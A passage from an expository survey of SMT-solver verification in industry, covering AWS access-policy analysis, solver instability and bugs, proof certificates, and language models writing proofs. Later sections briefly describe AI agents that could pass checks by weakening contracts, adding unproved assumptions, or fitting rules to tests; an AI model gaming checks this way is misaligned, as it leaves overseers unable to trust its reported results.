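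In June 2025, AWS also extended IAM Access Analyzer to report access inside a customer's organisation. The customer selects important resources, and the tool evaluates all the relevant policies to list the users and roles that can access them. This analysis covers fewer types of resource than the analysis of outside access, and AWS limits it to organisations with no more than 70,000 users and roles.

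A customer who receives a finding still has to repair the policy. *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*, by D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues, describes a way to generate a more restrictive version of a given policy.

### Cedar, a language designed for analysis

AWS extended the IAM language over many years to meet customers' needs, and had to find an encoding for each feature afterwards. Cedar, the newer authorization language whose specification AWS wrote in Lean, was designed for analysis from the start. Developers use it to set permissions inside their own applications, such as who may edit a shared document. Its "permit" and "forbid" policies combine the same way as IAM's "allow" and "deny" statements.

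Cedar has no loops and no general regular expressions, though it keeps the star wildcard. Developers can also declare the types of data that their policies use. This allows an analysis tool to translate the policies into a formula without quantifiers. For example, a developer might split one rule into two while adding a restriction:

```
before:   permit if   the user owns the document  or  the document is public

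after:    permit if   the user owns the document
          permit if   the document is public  and  the user is not suspended
```

The solver searches for a request on which the two versions differ, and finds one in which a suspended user asks to read someone else's public document. The change is correct if the developer meant to block such users, but a mistake if the aim was only to tidy up the rule.

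Groups are harder to encode because they can contain other groups. A user in group A also belongs to group C if A is part of B and B is part of C. A general rule for this would need a quantifier over all groups. But a given set of policies refers to only a limited number of users, groups and documents, so the tool can write out the rule for just those.

AWS designed Cedar so that the translation could be sound and complete. If the solver finds no difference between two versions, none exists, and any difference it does find corresponds to a possible request. IAM Access Analyzer does not offer the second guarantee, since its findings can include requests that the policy denies.

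### What a "not public" verdict leaves out

AWS introduced Zelkova to customers with the line "Other techniques guess and check, but Zelkova knows." This fairly describes its advantage over testing individual requests, except when the solvers time out. But Zelkova establishes only that a policy is not public under AWS's definition, so several risks remain.

A policy that is not public can still give access to the wrong people. If a customer mistypes an account number, the policy gives a stranger's account access. IAM Access Analyzer would list that account as a finding, but someone would have to notice that the number was wrong. A policy can also allow access from up to 16.7 million internet addresses without counting as public.

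The analysis of outside access also does not cover people inside the organisation. It treats an employee's access to salary records as safe, even if the records have nothing to do with the employee's job. The newer internal analysis can report such access, but only for resources the customer has selected.

A customer who trusts another company's account has little control over who uses that account. AWS says IAM Access Analyzer does not examine the users and roles in an outside account, partly to protect the account owner's privacy. A policy can also correctly allow requests from a thief who has a trusted user's password, or from a trusted application that copies private data to a public website.

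IAM Access Analyzer's findings can be out of date, because it usually takes up to about 30 minutes to check a changed policy and may take up to 24 hours if it is not notified of the change. It analyses outside access only in the geographical regions where the customer has turned it on, and it does not report access by AWS's own services. It also reports a finding when it cannot fully determine whether a statement gives an outsider access, so some findings are false alarms.

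## When the solver times out, changes its answer or is wrong

The checks at AWS also depend on the solvers. A solver may run out of time on a query, or solve one version of it and fail on another that differs only in variable names. Engineers usually notice these failures because no answer arrives. A wrong answer is harder to notice, since a false "unsat" looks exactly like a proof.

### Upgrading a solver at AWS

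AWS planned to replace CVC4 with cvc5 in Zelkova's portfolio, partly because cvc5 could produce proofs of its unsat answers. Engineers compared the two on about 15,000 queries that took between 1 second and Zelkova's limit of 30 seconds. Version 0.0.4 of cvc5 solved some queries on which CVC4 timed out, but timed out on others that CVC4 solved.

Zelkova treats a timeout as "public", so a customer could lose access if an upgrade caused new timeouts. AWS considered this unacceptable for even one customer, which meant it could not simply weigh an upgrade's gains against its losses.

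Engineers found and fixed the fault behind some of the timeouts. Even then, CVC4 was twice as fast as cvc5 on many queries that took about a second, which mattered because customers have to wait for the result when they attach a policy. AWS therefore added cvc5 version 0.0.7 to the portfolio and kept CVC4 beside it. In early tests, version 1.0.0 did not beat either earlier version of cvc5 on every query, so AWS faced the same choice again.

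Keeping old solvers means engineers have to patch every version in which they find a bug. Zelkova uses the first answer it receives, so a wrong answer from any one solver can become the result.

In a second experiment, AWS ran each query in its original form and in five shuffled forms. A standard tool from the SMT competition reordered the assertions and terms and renamed the variables without changing a query's meaning. cvc5 solved more of the original queries than CVC4 did, but its times varied much more after shuffling, and several queries timed out. AWS had developed its usual encoding by trial and error, so the original order may have suited the solvers unusually well. Both experiments used only slow queries, so they do not show how often customers would notice a difference.

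### Proof instability

A solver makes many choices that logic doesn't determine, such as which statement to guess first or which instance of a quantified formula to add next. It may make them based on the order in which assertions appear or on a random number. A different order leads to different conflicts and learned clauses. If the formula has no quantifiers and belongs to a decidable class, this usually affects only the running time. With quantifiers, the solver may miss the instance it needs or spend its time on thousands of useless ones.

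In program verification, this leads to proof instability, in which a previously successful proof fails after a change that does not affect its meaning. In *Mariposa*, Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2023) measured instability on 17,043 queries from six verified systems. For each query, they created 60 variants by reordering assertions, 60 by renaming symbols and 60 by changing Z3's random seed. Each run had a 60-second limit. They classed a query as unstable if Z3 solved between 5% and 95% of its variants, and used statistical tests to allow for the small samples. They did not count a query as unstable if its successful runs took close to 60 seconds, because the time limit might have caused the failures.

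With Z3 4.12.1, 2.6% of the queries were unstable. The share was 5.0% for Komodo, a security hypervisor written in Dafny, but only about 0.2% for vWasm, a compiler written in F* whose developers had limited their use of quantifiers and chosen triggers by hand. Raising the time limit to 150 seconds on two of the projects barely changed the share of unstable queries.

A program is verified only if every one of its queries succeeds, so even a 2.6% share of unstable queries can prevent verification. One version of VeriBetrKV, a storage system, had 155 unstable queries out of 5,325. Instability may be more common during development, because the researchers tested finished projects whose developers had probably repaired the worst proofs.

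Upgrades to Z3 caused some of the instability. Between versions 4.8.5 and 4.8.8, 285 queries went from stable to unstable. Zhou and colleagues searched the 1,453 code changes between those versions and traced the instability of 192 of these queries to two changes. Both were small edits to how Z3 orders the parts of an "or". Z3's developers had independently identified the same two edits and merged a fix.

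### Causes and repairs

A verifier usually includes far more background facts in a query than the proof needs. In *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification* (2024), Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues used unsatisfiable cores to show that 96% to 99.9% of the assertions in a typical query were irrelevant. When they gave Z3 only the core, 78% of the unstable queries became stable.

A developer cannot use this directly, because the solver produces the core only after finding a proof. The researchers therefore wrote a tool, Shake, that estimates beforehand which assertions are relevant. It starts with the symbols in the property to prove and finds the assertions that mention them. It then adds the symbols in those assertions, searches again, and drops the assertions it reaches last. Shake reduced instability by 29% with Z3 and 41% with cvc5.

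Another approach is to repair each unstable proof separately. In *Cazamariposas*, Zhou, Shah and colleagues compare a variant that succeeds with one that fails and look for quantified formulas that the solver instantiated much more or much less often in the failed run. Their tool then deletes a suspect formula, or adds the instances that the successful proof used, and tests whether the query is now stable. Deleting an assumption cannot make a false property provable, so the repaired proof is still valid.

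The tool repaired 70% of 615 unstable queries from 12 projects, and 87% of those repairs involved a single formula. In one case from Verus, a Rust verifier that also uses Z3, the formula responsible was the definition of a function in an unrelated library, which a programmer would have had little reason to suspect.

A method by Amrollahi and colleagues rewrites every query into a standard form so that names and order no longer matter. Zhou and colleagues report that with this method, instability fell by 20% on one set of queries but rose by 76% on another, and rose by 4% overall.

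The verifier's design may also affect stability. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) applied the Mariposa test to projects written in Verus. One project had no unstable queries out of 363, and another had only 5 out of 1,472. The proofs differ between projects, so these results cannot be compared directly with those for Dafny or F*.

Queries from other kinds of tools can be unstable too. Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, tested 60,000 shuffled queries from bounded model checking, symbolic execution and the SMT competition. In random samples, between 0% and 9% of the original queries were unstable, depending on the source and the solver. Z3 was stable on all 100 random queries from symbolic execution, which it solved in about a second on average. But among model-checking queries selected because Z3 or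 cvc5 had timed out on them, Z3 was unstable on 29%. Slower queries tended to vary more. The samples were small, and the paper defines "unstable" differently from Mariposa, so the percentages can't be compared directly with Mariposa's.

Researchers disagree about how much instability is avoidable. No solver can prove every true property of programs, so some valid proofs will always fail. But in *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues suggest that much of the instability verifiers see today comes from engineering problems that developers can fix. The two edits to Z3 support this view, although they explain only one set of regressions. In *Instability Track for SMT-COMP*, Shah, Zhou and colleagues propose that the annual competition also score solvers on stability, which would give developers a reason to look for such problems.

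### An old proof and a new prover

Instability can also affect code that nobody has edited. AdaCore sells tools for SPARK, a version of the Ada language with contracts that SMT solvers help to check. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes code for moving data between memory buffers. He had proved the code correct seven years earlier, but the proof no longer worked with the newest prover.

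Ochem, AdaCore's chief product officer, expected the repair to take him several days, so he gave the task to an AI agent, a language model that can edit files and run the prover. With a few general hints, the agent completed the proof in about an hour. In a second session, it simplified the proof enough to lower the prover's time limit from 600 seconds to 120.

This is a vendor's account of one case. The case was favourable because the code already contained much of the reasoning for the proof and the prover identified each check that failed. The prover checks any assertion an agent adds, so a bad hint cannot by itself produce a false proof. An agent could still get a program accepted by weakening its contract or adding an unproved assumption, so a person should review those changes. AdaCore published the edits, so others can review them.

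### How often solvers are wrong

Researchers look for wrong answers by fuzzing the solvers. *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (2020) describes a year of tests on Z3 and CVC4 with a tool called OpFuzz. OpFuzz replaces an operator in an existing formula with another that accepts the same types, such as < with ≥. If one solver answers sat for the new formula and the other answers unsat, one of them is wrong.

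The researchers reported 1,092 bugs, and the solvers' developers confirmed 819 distinct ones. Of these, 184 were soundness bugs, which make a solver give the wrong answer about whether a formula has a model. Twenty-seven were in CVC4 and the rest were in Z3. About 60% of all confirmed bugs appeared in the solvers' default modes.

*Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing* (Mansur, Wüstholz and colleagues, 2020) presented STORM, a tool that tests a solver without needing a second one. STORM builds formulas that must have a model, so any unsat answer is wrong. It found 29 previously unknown critical bugs in seven solvers. *Once4All* (2025) presented a fuzzer for Z3 and cvc5 in which a language model writes the programs that generate test formulas.

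These counts show that wrong answers occur in mature solvers, but not how often they affect real tools. A fuzzer deliberately creates unusual formulas, while a program checker sends thousands of similar ones. New features carry a particular risk. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, found a wrong answer in the theory of finite sets that Z3 had added that year:

```
B is a subset of {0, 1, 2, 3}
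0 is in B
the union of B with itself has 4 elements
```

The set {0, 1, 2, 3} satisfies all three conditions, but Z3 returned unsat. Philipp reported three defects to Z3's maintainers on 18 November 2026, including this one. The maintainers closed all three reports within three days, two with a fix. None of the defects could affect Verus's queries, because those do not use the features involved.

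### What a proof certificate records

A sat answer is easy to check if the formula has no quantifiers. A short program can substitute the values from the model and calculate whether the formula is true. For the 8-bit midpoint, it only has to redo the calculation with 200 and 100. An unsat answer gives no values to test. Without a proof, the program would have to try every assignment. The firewall comparison has 2⁴⁸ assignments, and most formulas about integers have infinitely many.

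A proof certificate is a record of the solver's reasoning that a small independent program can check. Philipp gives an example with three assertions, shown here in simplified form. Here p is an uninterpreted function that returns true or false:

```
1  a = b                                           input
2  p(a)                                            input
3  not p(b)                                        input
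4  not (a = b)  or  p(a) = p(b)                    rule for functions
5  not (p(a) = p(b))  or  not p(a)  or  p(b)       rule for equality
6  contradiction                                   from 1, 4, 2, 5, 3
```

The checker first confirms that lines 1 to 3 occur in the query. It then confirms that line 4 follows the rule that equal inputs give equal outputs, and that line 5 matches a fixed template.

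For line 6, the checker goes through the listed lines in order. Line 1 makes a = b true, so line 4 forces p(a) = p(b). Line 2 makes p(a) true, so line 5 forces p(b), which contradicts line 3. The certificate specifies every step, so the checker need not search for a proof. It can also ignore any reasoning the contradiction does not depend on.

Other theories need different evidence. For linear arithmetic, the solver can record a multiplier for each inequality, chosen so that the multiplied inequalities add up to a contradiction. For example, x + y ≤ 0, x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 1 cannot all be true. With the last two written as −x ≤ −1 and −y ≤ −1, and every multiplier set to 1, the three add up to 0 ≤ −2, which is false. For a quantified formula, the certificate records which term the solver substituted. For bit-vectors, a checker has to confirm both the translation into true/false logic and the proof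 that follows.

Preprocessing is harder to record, because every simplification of the formula needs its own justification. *Alethe* (Schurr, 2021) cites these simplifications and the variety of theory solvers as reasons why no standard format had emerged. If a solver cannot justify a step, the certificate leaves that step unproved, and the checker can confirm only the other steps.

### The state of proof checking

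*Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) states that program verifiers do not check solver proofs. cvc5 has more complete tools for checking them than Z3. It can write proofs for the Ethos checker or in Alethe, a format that Schurr and others developed for several solvers. In the tests for *Lean-SMT* (2025), Ethos verified 98% of cvc5's proofs, though cvc5 sometimes left proof steps unjustified.

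Z3 can also produce proofs, but in its own format, which records reasoning in large steps and does not cover all of Z3's theories. *Challenging Benchmarks for Diagrammatic Equivalence of Circuits in TPTP and SMT-LIB* (2026) left Z3 out of its experiments because they required proofs that an independent program could check.

Recording a proof can also slow the solver down or force it to switch off optimisations. Shah and colleagues measured the share of queries that each solver proved within 60 seconds. Their own solver, Sundance, always records a proof:

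| Source of queries | Z3, no proofs | Z3, with proofs | cvc5, with proofs | Sundance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verus, new test set | 99.8% | 97.7% | 95.3% | 90.2% |
| Dafny | 98.0% | 66.5% | 69.8% | 73.7% |
| F* | 97.8% | 97.7% | 54.9% | 56.7% |

The first two columns show that turning on proof production made almost no difference to Z3 on the F* queries but stopped it from solving nearly a third of the Dafny queries. The comparison between solvers favours Z3 because every query came from a project whose developers had already verified it with Z3.

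The Sundance solver has about 13,600 lines of code, compared with about 519,000 for Z3 and 358,000 for cvc5. It supports only the features that program verifiers commonly use and does little preprocessing, which makes its reasoning easier to record. All its proofs in the experiment passed a checker except one, on which the checker timed out. However, the checker can call other SMT solvers to confirm steps about arithmetic or functions, and users must then trust those solvers too.

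Philipp modified Z3 to write more detailed certificates. AI agents wrote the code for this and for two checkers, and formal proofs that the checkers accept only valid certificates. One checker comes from the proof assistant Isabelle, and the other is a faster program verified with Verus. These two and a separate checker for bit-vectors certified all 3,726 queries from 20 Rust packages. Checking took about 1,345 seconds, roughly as long as the original verification, but one package took seven times as long to check as to verify.

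This is good evidence that a verifier can check every answer it receives from Z3, but it comes only from Philipp's own packages, including the checkers themselves. He designed the format around the features those packages use. The format does not cover strings, for example, so it could not certify Zelkova's queries.

### What still has to be trusted

A valid certificate proves that one formula has no model. Whether the software works also depends on several other things:

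- **The checker and the way it reads its input.** Philipp found that drat-trim, a widely used proof checker for plain true/false logic, read the number −010 as −8. It therefore accepted a "proof" that a satisfiable formula had no model. Sundance had a different problem. It ignored push and pop commands, so it could write a valid proof for a formula other than the one in the query.
- **The encoding.** Philipp knew of three bugs in the part of Verus that translates Rust into formulas. Each allowed Verus to accept a false postcondition. Z3 correctly answered unsat and the certificate was valid, but the formula did not match the program.
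- **The specification.** A certificate cannot reveal an omission such as the missing milliseconds in the AWS authorization engine's specification.
- **The environment model.** A certificate does not check the descriptions of Windows functions or Java libraries that a proof relies on.
- **The compiler and the hardware.** Most of these proofs concern source code, so a compiler bug can introduce an error afterwards. The processor must also behave as the proof assumes, which was one of the gaps in the Hyper-V project.

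## What made these deployments scale

Companies have run solver-based checks for years despite timeouts, unstable proofs and occasional wrong answers. The table compares the five uses described so far. Hyper-V and the AWS authorization engine share a column because both projects tried to prove a whole program correct.

| | Windows drivers (SDV) | File parsers (SAGE) | Whole programs (Hyper-V, AWS engine) | Azure network rules (SecGuru) | AWS access policies (Zelkova) |
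|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property checked | Order of calls to the Windows kernel | Crashes and invalid memory accesses | Full contracts, function by function | Which packets get through, and where they go | Who can gain access |
| Author of the specification | Microsoft, once for many drivers | Nobody, since a crash is always wrong | Verification engineers, for each program | Network engineers, as contracts for many devices | AWS; most customers only review findings |
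| What the input language allows | C, with loops and pointers | Windows machine code | Annotated C, or Dafny | Ranges of numbers, no loops | Text patterns with wildcards, no loops |
| Response to "unknown" | SDV tries a second engine, then reports no result | SAGE moves on to another path | An engineer reworks the proof | No published rule; Azure's own lists took under a second per check | The policy counts as public |
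| Cost of a false alarm | A developer's time, and trouble with certification | Little, since a file reproduces each crash | Expert time spent on correct code | An engineer's time, or a delayed change | A needless review, or lost access for legitimate users |
| Scale reached | Required for Microsoft's own Windows 7 drivers | About 10 billion constraints by 2020 | 20% of a 100,000-line hypervisor; all of a 2,751-line engine | Over 5 billion queries a day, together with RCDC | A billion solver calls a day by 2022 |

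### Three meanings of scale

The figures in the last row measure different things. SecGuru and Zelkova answer huge numbers of small, independent queries. SDV checked a lot of code against shallow rules about the order of events. The Hyper-V and AWS engine teams each tried to prove deep properties of a single program. SAGE uses small queries to explore large programs, but it never explores one completely.

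Query counts are a poor measure of usefulness. Bjørner (2016), in *Network Verification*, reported that Z3 had solved more than 10 billion constraints for SAGE and similar tools. At 5 billion queries a day, Azure's network checkers would pass that total in two days. But SAGE used its queries to find about a third of the bugs that file fuzzing found in Windows 7, while most of Azure's queries confirm that nothing is wrong. In its early years, Azure's SecGuru checker raised about one alert for every 1,300 checks.

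The work per query also varies widely. Lal and Qadeer allowed up to 50 minutes for each driver check, whereas Zelkova stops a solver after 30 seconds. A single engine took about 15 days to run the 5,166 driver checks one after another, or about four minutes per check. At that rate, a billion checks would take about 8,000 machine-years. Zelkova finishes 99% of its queries within 0.16 seconds, and a billion queries at 0.16 seconds each would take about five machine-years. The drivers were some of the hardest the SDV team had seen, so the typical gap is smaller, but SDV could not have run at Zelkova's volume.

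Human effort limits the verification of whole programs. The AWS authorization engine handles a billion requests per second without calling the solver. Dafny calls the solver when engineers change the code, and the compiled Java then runs without it. The proof work therefore grows with the amount of code rather than with traffic. On Hyper-V, verification took about seven person-days per function.

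Success at one kind of scale does not carry over to another, even inside one company. Microsoft shipped a Z3-based version of SDV in 2009, but its Hyper-V project, which also used Z3, ended the next year with most of the code unverified. AWS launched IAM Access Analyzer in 2019. According to Chakarov and colleagues, AWS decided that same year that its authorization engine needed stronger assurance, and replacing the engine took four years. The finished proof also does not help a customer decide whether a policy gives access to the right people.

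### Narrow domains with a fixed meaning

One explanation for the successes is that the tools work in narrow domains where every input has a precise meaning. Azure's firewall rules are the strongest evidence for this. According to Microsoft Research, it was clear early in the development of Azure's network that the rule lists could be written directly as logical formulas. Engineers did not have to simplify the lists or guess what a rule meant.

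Eleven people interviewed for *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (Brugger, Denis and Müller, 2025) said that verification is feasible only when the requirements are well defined, or that it is of limited use when they are unclear. The researchers interviewed 30 people with experience of program proofs and analysed 29 of the interviews.

SAGE does not fit this explanation, because it works on machine code for hundreds of different applications. It can tolerate a poor encoding because it runs the program on every input the solver produces. A narrow domain matters much more when a company relies on an unsat result, since no test run would reveal an error in the formula.

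### Specifications that users do not write

Zelkova and SDV both spare their users from writing specifications. Microsoft's rules took years to develop, but the same rules served thousands of drivers.

In interviews, Brugger and colleagues found that the bottleneck in some projects was turning what people wanted into a formal specification. They had expected proofs to be the hard part. Checking the specification is also difficult, and one interviewee remarked that "specifications are harder to understand than the code".

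Companies have used the same approach without SMT solvers. *Formal Methods in Industry*, a survey by ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues, describes a tool at Motorola that translates phone requirements written in a restricted form of English into a formal model and generates tests, so the testers never see the model. Some Motorola teams reported productivity gains of 40% to 50% in testing.

The AWS authorization engine is the exception, because engineers wrote its specification for one program and no other program could reuse it. The effort was justified because more than 200 services depend on that program. The engine also met most of the interviewees' conditions for a worthwhile proof. Twenty-two of the 29 mentioned how critical the software is, and eight mentioned how widely people use it. Few programs meet both conditions as well as this one, so its success is weak evidence about ordinary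 business software.

### Automation inside existing work

Engineers are more likely to use a tool that fits their existing work. SecGuru replaced manual "what-if" reviews of rule changes. According to Microsoft Research, it began as a service that caught errors in existing firewall policies and later became part of the process for building out Azure. Byron Cook, who founded AWS's automated reasoning group, told ter Beek and colleagues that the key was to build tools that "quietly but reliably change the behaviour of engineers".

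Small obstacles can stop adoption. One interviewee told Brugger and colleagues that many engineering teams had rejected automatically generated code because it looked horrible. AWS avoided this problem by writing a compiler that produced readable Java.

Fitting in with developers' usual tools is not enough to make verification scale. The annotations in Hyper-V did not interfere with those tools, but the team still did not finish the proof.

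### Faster solvers

Access policy checks are the strongest evidence that solver speed explains why these deployments scaled, because customers wait for the answer and a timeout can lock people out.

More than half of the extra defects that Corral found in drivers came from its different assumption about pointers, not from solver speed. Lal and Qadeer call this a side effect of changing engines, and say they had not known that SLAM's assumption was too strong.

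A solver must answer before the user loses patience or the service has to act. Once it is that fast, accuracy and predictability seem to matter more than further speed. The time limit is short for people writing proofs. One interviewee told Brugger and colleagues that waiting more than ten seconds was annoying, and another called anything over 30 seconds without useful feedback unbearable. Of the 29 interviewees, 16 were concerned about performance, so faster solvers could still make a large difference to proofs of whole programs.

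The comparison table suggests that scaling also depends on who has to deal with an unanswered query. SAGE tries another path and Zelkova applies a default, whereas in a program proof an engineer has to investigate each failure. This would explain why adding machines can increase the number of queries, while proving more code takes more specialists. Five cases are too few to establish this explanation, but it fits them better than solver speed does.

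### How Amazon divides the work

Amazon does not rely on solvers for most of the methods it describes for checking its own services. Brooker and Desai, in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, explain which method the company uses where:

| Task | Method |
|---|---|
| Designs of storage, database and computing services | Models in the languages TLA+ and P, which a tool searches for errors |
| Running systems | PObserve, which compares logs with the P model |
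| ShardStore, part of the S3 storage service | Tests on random inputs, with simulated hardware failures |
| Aurora Limitless, a database split across machines | Random queries, with results compared against the unsplit version |
| Critical security boundaries | Proofs, with tools such as Dafny and Kani |
| Optimised encryption code | Proofs in HOL Light, an interactive theorem prover |

Many AWS engineers struggled to learn TLA+, which resembles mathematics more than programming. *A Systematic Literature Review on a Decade of Industrial TLA+ Practice* (2024) also found that a steep learning curve held back the use of TLA+ in industry. AWS has developed P since 2019 as a more familiar alternative. In P, engineers describe a system as state machines that send one another messages, which is close to how they already think about their services.

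AWS reserves proof for code where a mistake would be especially serious or an optimisation especially valuable. For example, engineers used Kani, which analyses Rust code, to prove properties of the part of Firecracker that imitates disks and network cards. Firecracker separates customers' virtual machines from the computer they run on. The HOL Light proofs covered changes that increased the throughput of RSA encryption by up to 94% on one of Amazon's processors.

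Brooker and Desai add that engineers can use one specification to check a design, supply the expected answers in tests and monitor the finished system. This spreads the effort of writing it over several uses, much as SDV spread the effort of writing a rule over many drivers. They report "excellent returns" on these methods but give no figures for costs or savings.

### Who reports the successes

Almost all the numbers in the comparison table come from people who built the tools or worked for the company that did. Their papers contain details that outsiders could not have obtained, and several report failures. But a team is more likely to write about a tool that worked, and a company has little reason to describe one it abandoned. The published cases therefore show that each kind of scale is possible, but not how often companies try and fail.

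Surveys of success stories do not solve this problem. Ter Beek and colleagues say they chose their examples based on their own expertise and experience. One of the 15 authors works at AWS, and they wrote the paper to argue that universities should teach formal methods. The paper repeats a claim by SAGE's developers that SAGE found a third of the file-fuzzing bugs in Windows 7, so it does not independently confirm that figure.

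Insiders' accounts differ on how AWS checked that S3 always returns the latest version of a file. Ter Beek and colleagues write that AWS used Dafny to verify this, while Brooker and Desai credit P with checking the feature's design. The two accounts may describe different parts of the work, but neither mentions the other language in connection with this feature.

The benefits are also hard to measure. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) points out that engineers fix the bugs verification finds, so the failures never happen and there is hardly anything to count. The chapter instead offers industrial success stories as evidence, which again raises the problem of selection. Bounimova and colleagues claim that SAGE saved millions of dollars, but outsiders cannot check this without the crash counts that Microsoft kept private.

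Interviews and questionnaires give a broader view, though mostly from supporters. *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020) asked 130 prominent experts in the field 30 questions. Brugger and colleagues found most of their 30 interviewees through professional contacts. Twenty-one worked in universities or the public sector, and 17 helped to develop tools they used, but 27 of the interviews covered industrial projects.

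Nineteen of the 29 interviewees said that the amount of expertise required held back adoption. Twelve mentioned the difficulty of keeping proofs up to date as code changes, and ten questioned whether the benefits justified the cost. These complaints deserve more weight than the interviewees' praise, because people with a stake in verification have little reason to exaggerate its problems. The figures count only those who mentioned each problem, so others may have had it too.

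Evidence from engineers who do not build such tools is rarer. *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase* (Experience report, 2026) describes one team's experience and does not include a large user study. The team's recommendations are similar to those of the experts, who want tools that are easier to use and more automated.

Maintenance problems may appear only years after a tool is reported as a success. The research papers on SDV don't cover its later retirement, which Microsoft announced in a message to driver developers.

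## Code, proofs and rules written by language models

Few companies have the expertise that program proofs require, but language models can now supply some of it by writing code, invariants and proofs. This use is closest to the earlier successes when the model writes in a formal language, because a checker can then accept or reject the result.

### The propose-and-check loop

An engineer fixes the specification, and the language model and the checker then take turns:

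```
draft := the language model's first attempt
repeat:
    run the checker on the specification and the draft
    if the checker accepts the draft, stop
    pass the error or counterexample to the language model
    draft := its revised attempt
```

Suppose the language model is working on the Dafny method that finds the largest element of an array, and proposes the invariant that m is at least as large as every element up to and including position i. When the loop starts, i is 1 and m is a[0], so a[1] would have to be at most a[0], which is false for the array [2, 5]. Dafny reports that the invariant may not hold on entry. The language model changes "up to and including position i" to "before position i", and the proof succeeds.

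In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) considers proof scripts one of the best uses of language models, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI agent has to try again. If the checker is sound, whatever it accepts meets the specification, no matter who wrote it or how many attempts it took. With tests, repeated attempts are a risk, because an agent that keeps revising its code until 50 tests pass may end up with code that works only on those 50 inputs.

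The language model must not be free to edit the specification or add unproved assumptions. Dafny accepts `assume` statements without proof, so an agent that may use them freely can "prove" anything by assuming something false. Dafny does check invariants and other annotations, but most developers have never learned the logic needed to write them. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) describes dafny-annotator, which addresses this by combining language models with search strategies to add the annotations.

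### Google's verifier for policy rules

The Common Expression Language (CEL) is a small language for rules that other programs evaluate. For example, Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, can use CEL rules to decide which requests to admit. In August 2026 Google announced a verifier for CEL that uses Z3. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) explains that AI agents can now write and deploy such rules, and that an agent may fit a rule to the existing tests, so that it passes them but fails in production.

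In one example, an engineer assumes that every request uses either a low port or a high one and writes a rule that should therefore admit them all: port > 1024 or port ≤ 80. To check whether the rule is always true, the verifier searches for a port that makes it false. In SMT-LIB, the query is roughly:

```
(set-option :produce-models true)
(set-logic ALL)
(declare-const port Int)
(assert (not (or (> port 1024) (<= port 80))))
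(check-sat)
; sat
(get-value (port))
; for example ((port 81))
```

Google's verifier reports port 81 as a counterexample, the lowest of the 944 ports from 81 to 1024 that the rule excludes. This reveals an error if the engineer wanted to admit every request, but shows the rule working if the engineer wanted to block those ports. An agent that treats every counterexample as an error might change a correct rule until it admits every request.

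The verifier can also compare two versions of a rule. Google's example allows ports 80 and 443, but only in production. An agent shortens it:

```
before:   (is_prod && port == 80) || (is_prod && port == 443)
after:     is_prod && port == 80  ||  port == 443
```

In CEL, "and" (`&&`) binds more tightly than "or" (`||`), so the new version also allows port 443 when `is_prod` is false. The two versions differ only in this case, so any tests that omit it will pass. The correct short form groups the two port comparisons in parentheses.

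For longer policies, engineers can write invariants with assumptions and assertions. Google gives a policy that admits a program if the first condition below that applies leads to "yes":

```
the program is privileged and runs in production    -> yes
the user is an administrator or has approval        -> yes
otherwise                                           -> no

assume:   the user has no approval and is not an administrator
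assert:   the answer is no
```

The verifier returns a privileged program in production whose user belongs to no groups and has no approval. Deleting the first line of the policy would fix the error, since the second line already admits everyone with approval or administrator rights.

Some rules call custom functions that the verifier cannot translate. If the verifier treated such a function as unknown, Z3 could assign it return values that the real function never produces, causing a false alarm. The verifier therefore tracks whether a possible violation depends on an untranslated function, and if so reports "Inconclusive". Google claims this guarantees that every reported violation is real, but gives no measurements.

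A real fault that depends on a custom function also produces "Inconclusive", and Google's design does not stop a release for that verdict, so the fault could be released. Zelkova has the opposite default and treats an unanswered query about public access as a "yes". The CEL verifier also limits how deeply it compares nested lists, to keep quantifiers from running forever. Google does not explain which verdict the user gets at that limit, so its promise of certainty across all inputs is clearest for simple rules like the one about ports.

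### 1,276 translations with automatic specifications

Google's examples are small enough for a person to check. *lf-lean* reports a much larger test by Theorem, a software verification company. Language models had to translate all 1,276 statements in *Logical Foundations*, a textbook for the proof assistant Rocq, into Lean and prove each translation correct. They completed 97% without help. Theorem's staff solved six extremely difficult statements by hand in about two person-days, and the models then finished the rest. Theorem estimates that the whole task would have taken people about two years and nine months of work.

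A tool called rocq-dove generated the specifications, so nobody had to define "correct" separately for each statement. This was possible because the requirement was always the same: the Lean version had to match the Rocq original. Microsoft's driver rules saved effort in a similar way.

The 97% therefore measures how well language models write proofs when a reliable specification already exists. Most new software has no original to match. The textbook is also public, so the models may have seen it in training. Theorem also has a commercial interest in the result.

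### Turning fuzz tests into proofs

Theorem and Anthropic's Frontier Red Team applied the same idea to real libraries, taking the specifications from existing fuzz tests. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's language model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

Each library already had at least one fuzz harness, a short program that passes arbitrary bytes to the library. These harnesses came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software. According to *Pre-QED* (2026), the project compiled each library and harness into one program for RISC-V, an open processor design. Claude then wrote a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checked it. The property to prove was roughly:

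```
for every input shorter than 64 MB:
    the program exits normally, with no crash,
    no memory-safety error and no failed assertion
```

SAGE searched for violations of much the same property. The new project proved that it holds for 239 entry points, the places where a test harness passes data to a library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks.

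Attempting the proofs also exposed hundreds of bugs. The Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна, in *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*, describes one in an image decoder that appeared only with an input of almost 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. A fuzzer is unlikely to find such a bug because it mostly runs programs on small files. Another bug let a counter drop below zero during decompression, which could cause a write outside the permitted memory. Claude repaired bugs and wrote new proofs for the repaired programs, so some proofs do not apply to the versions people were using at the time.

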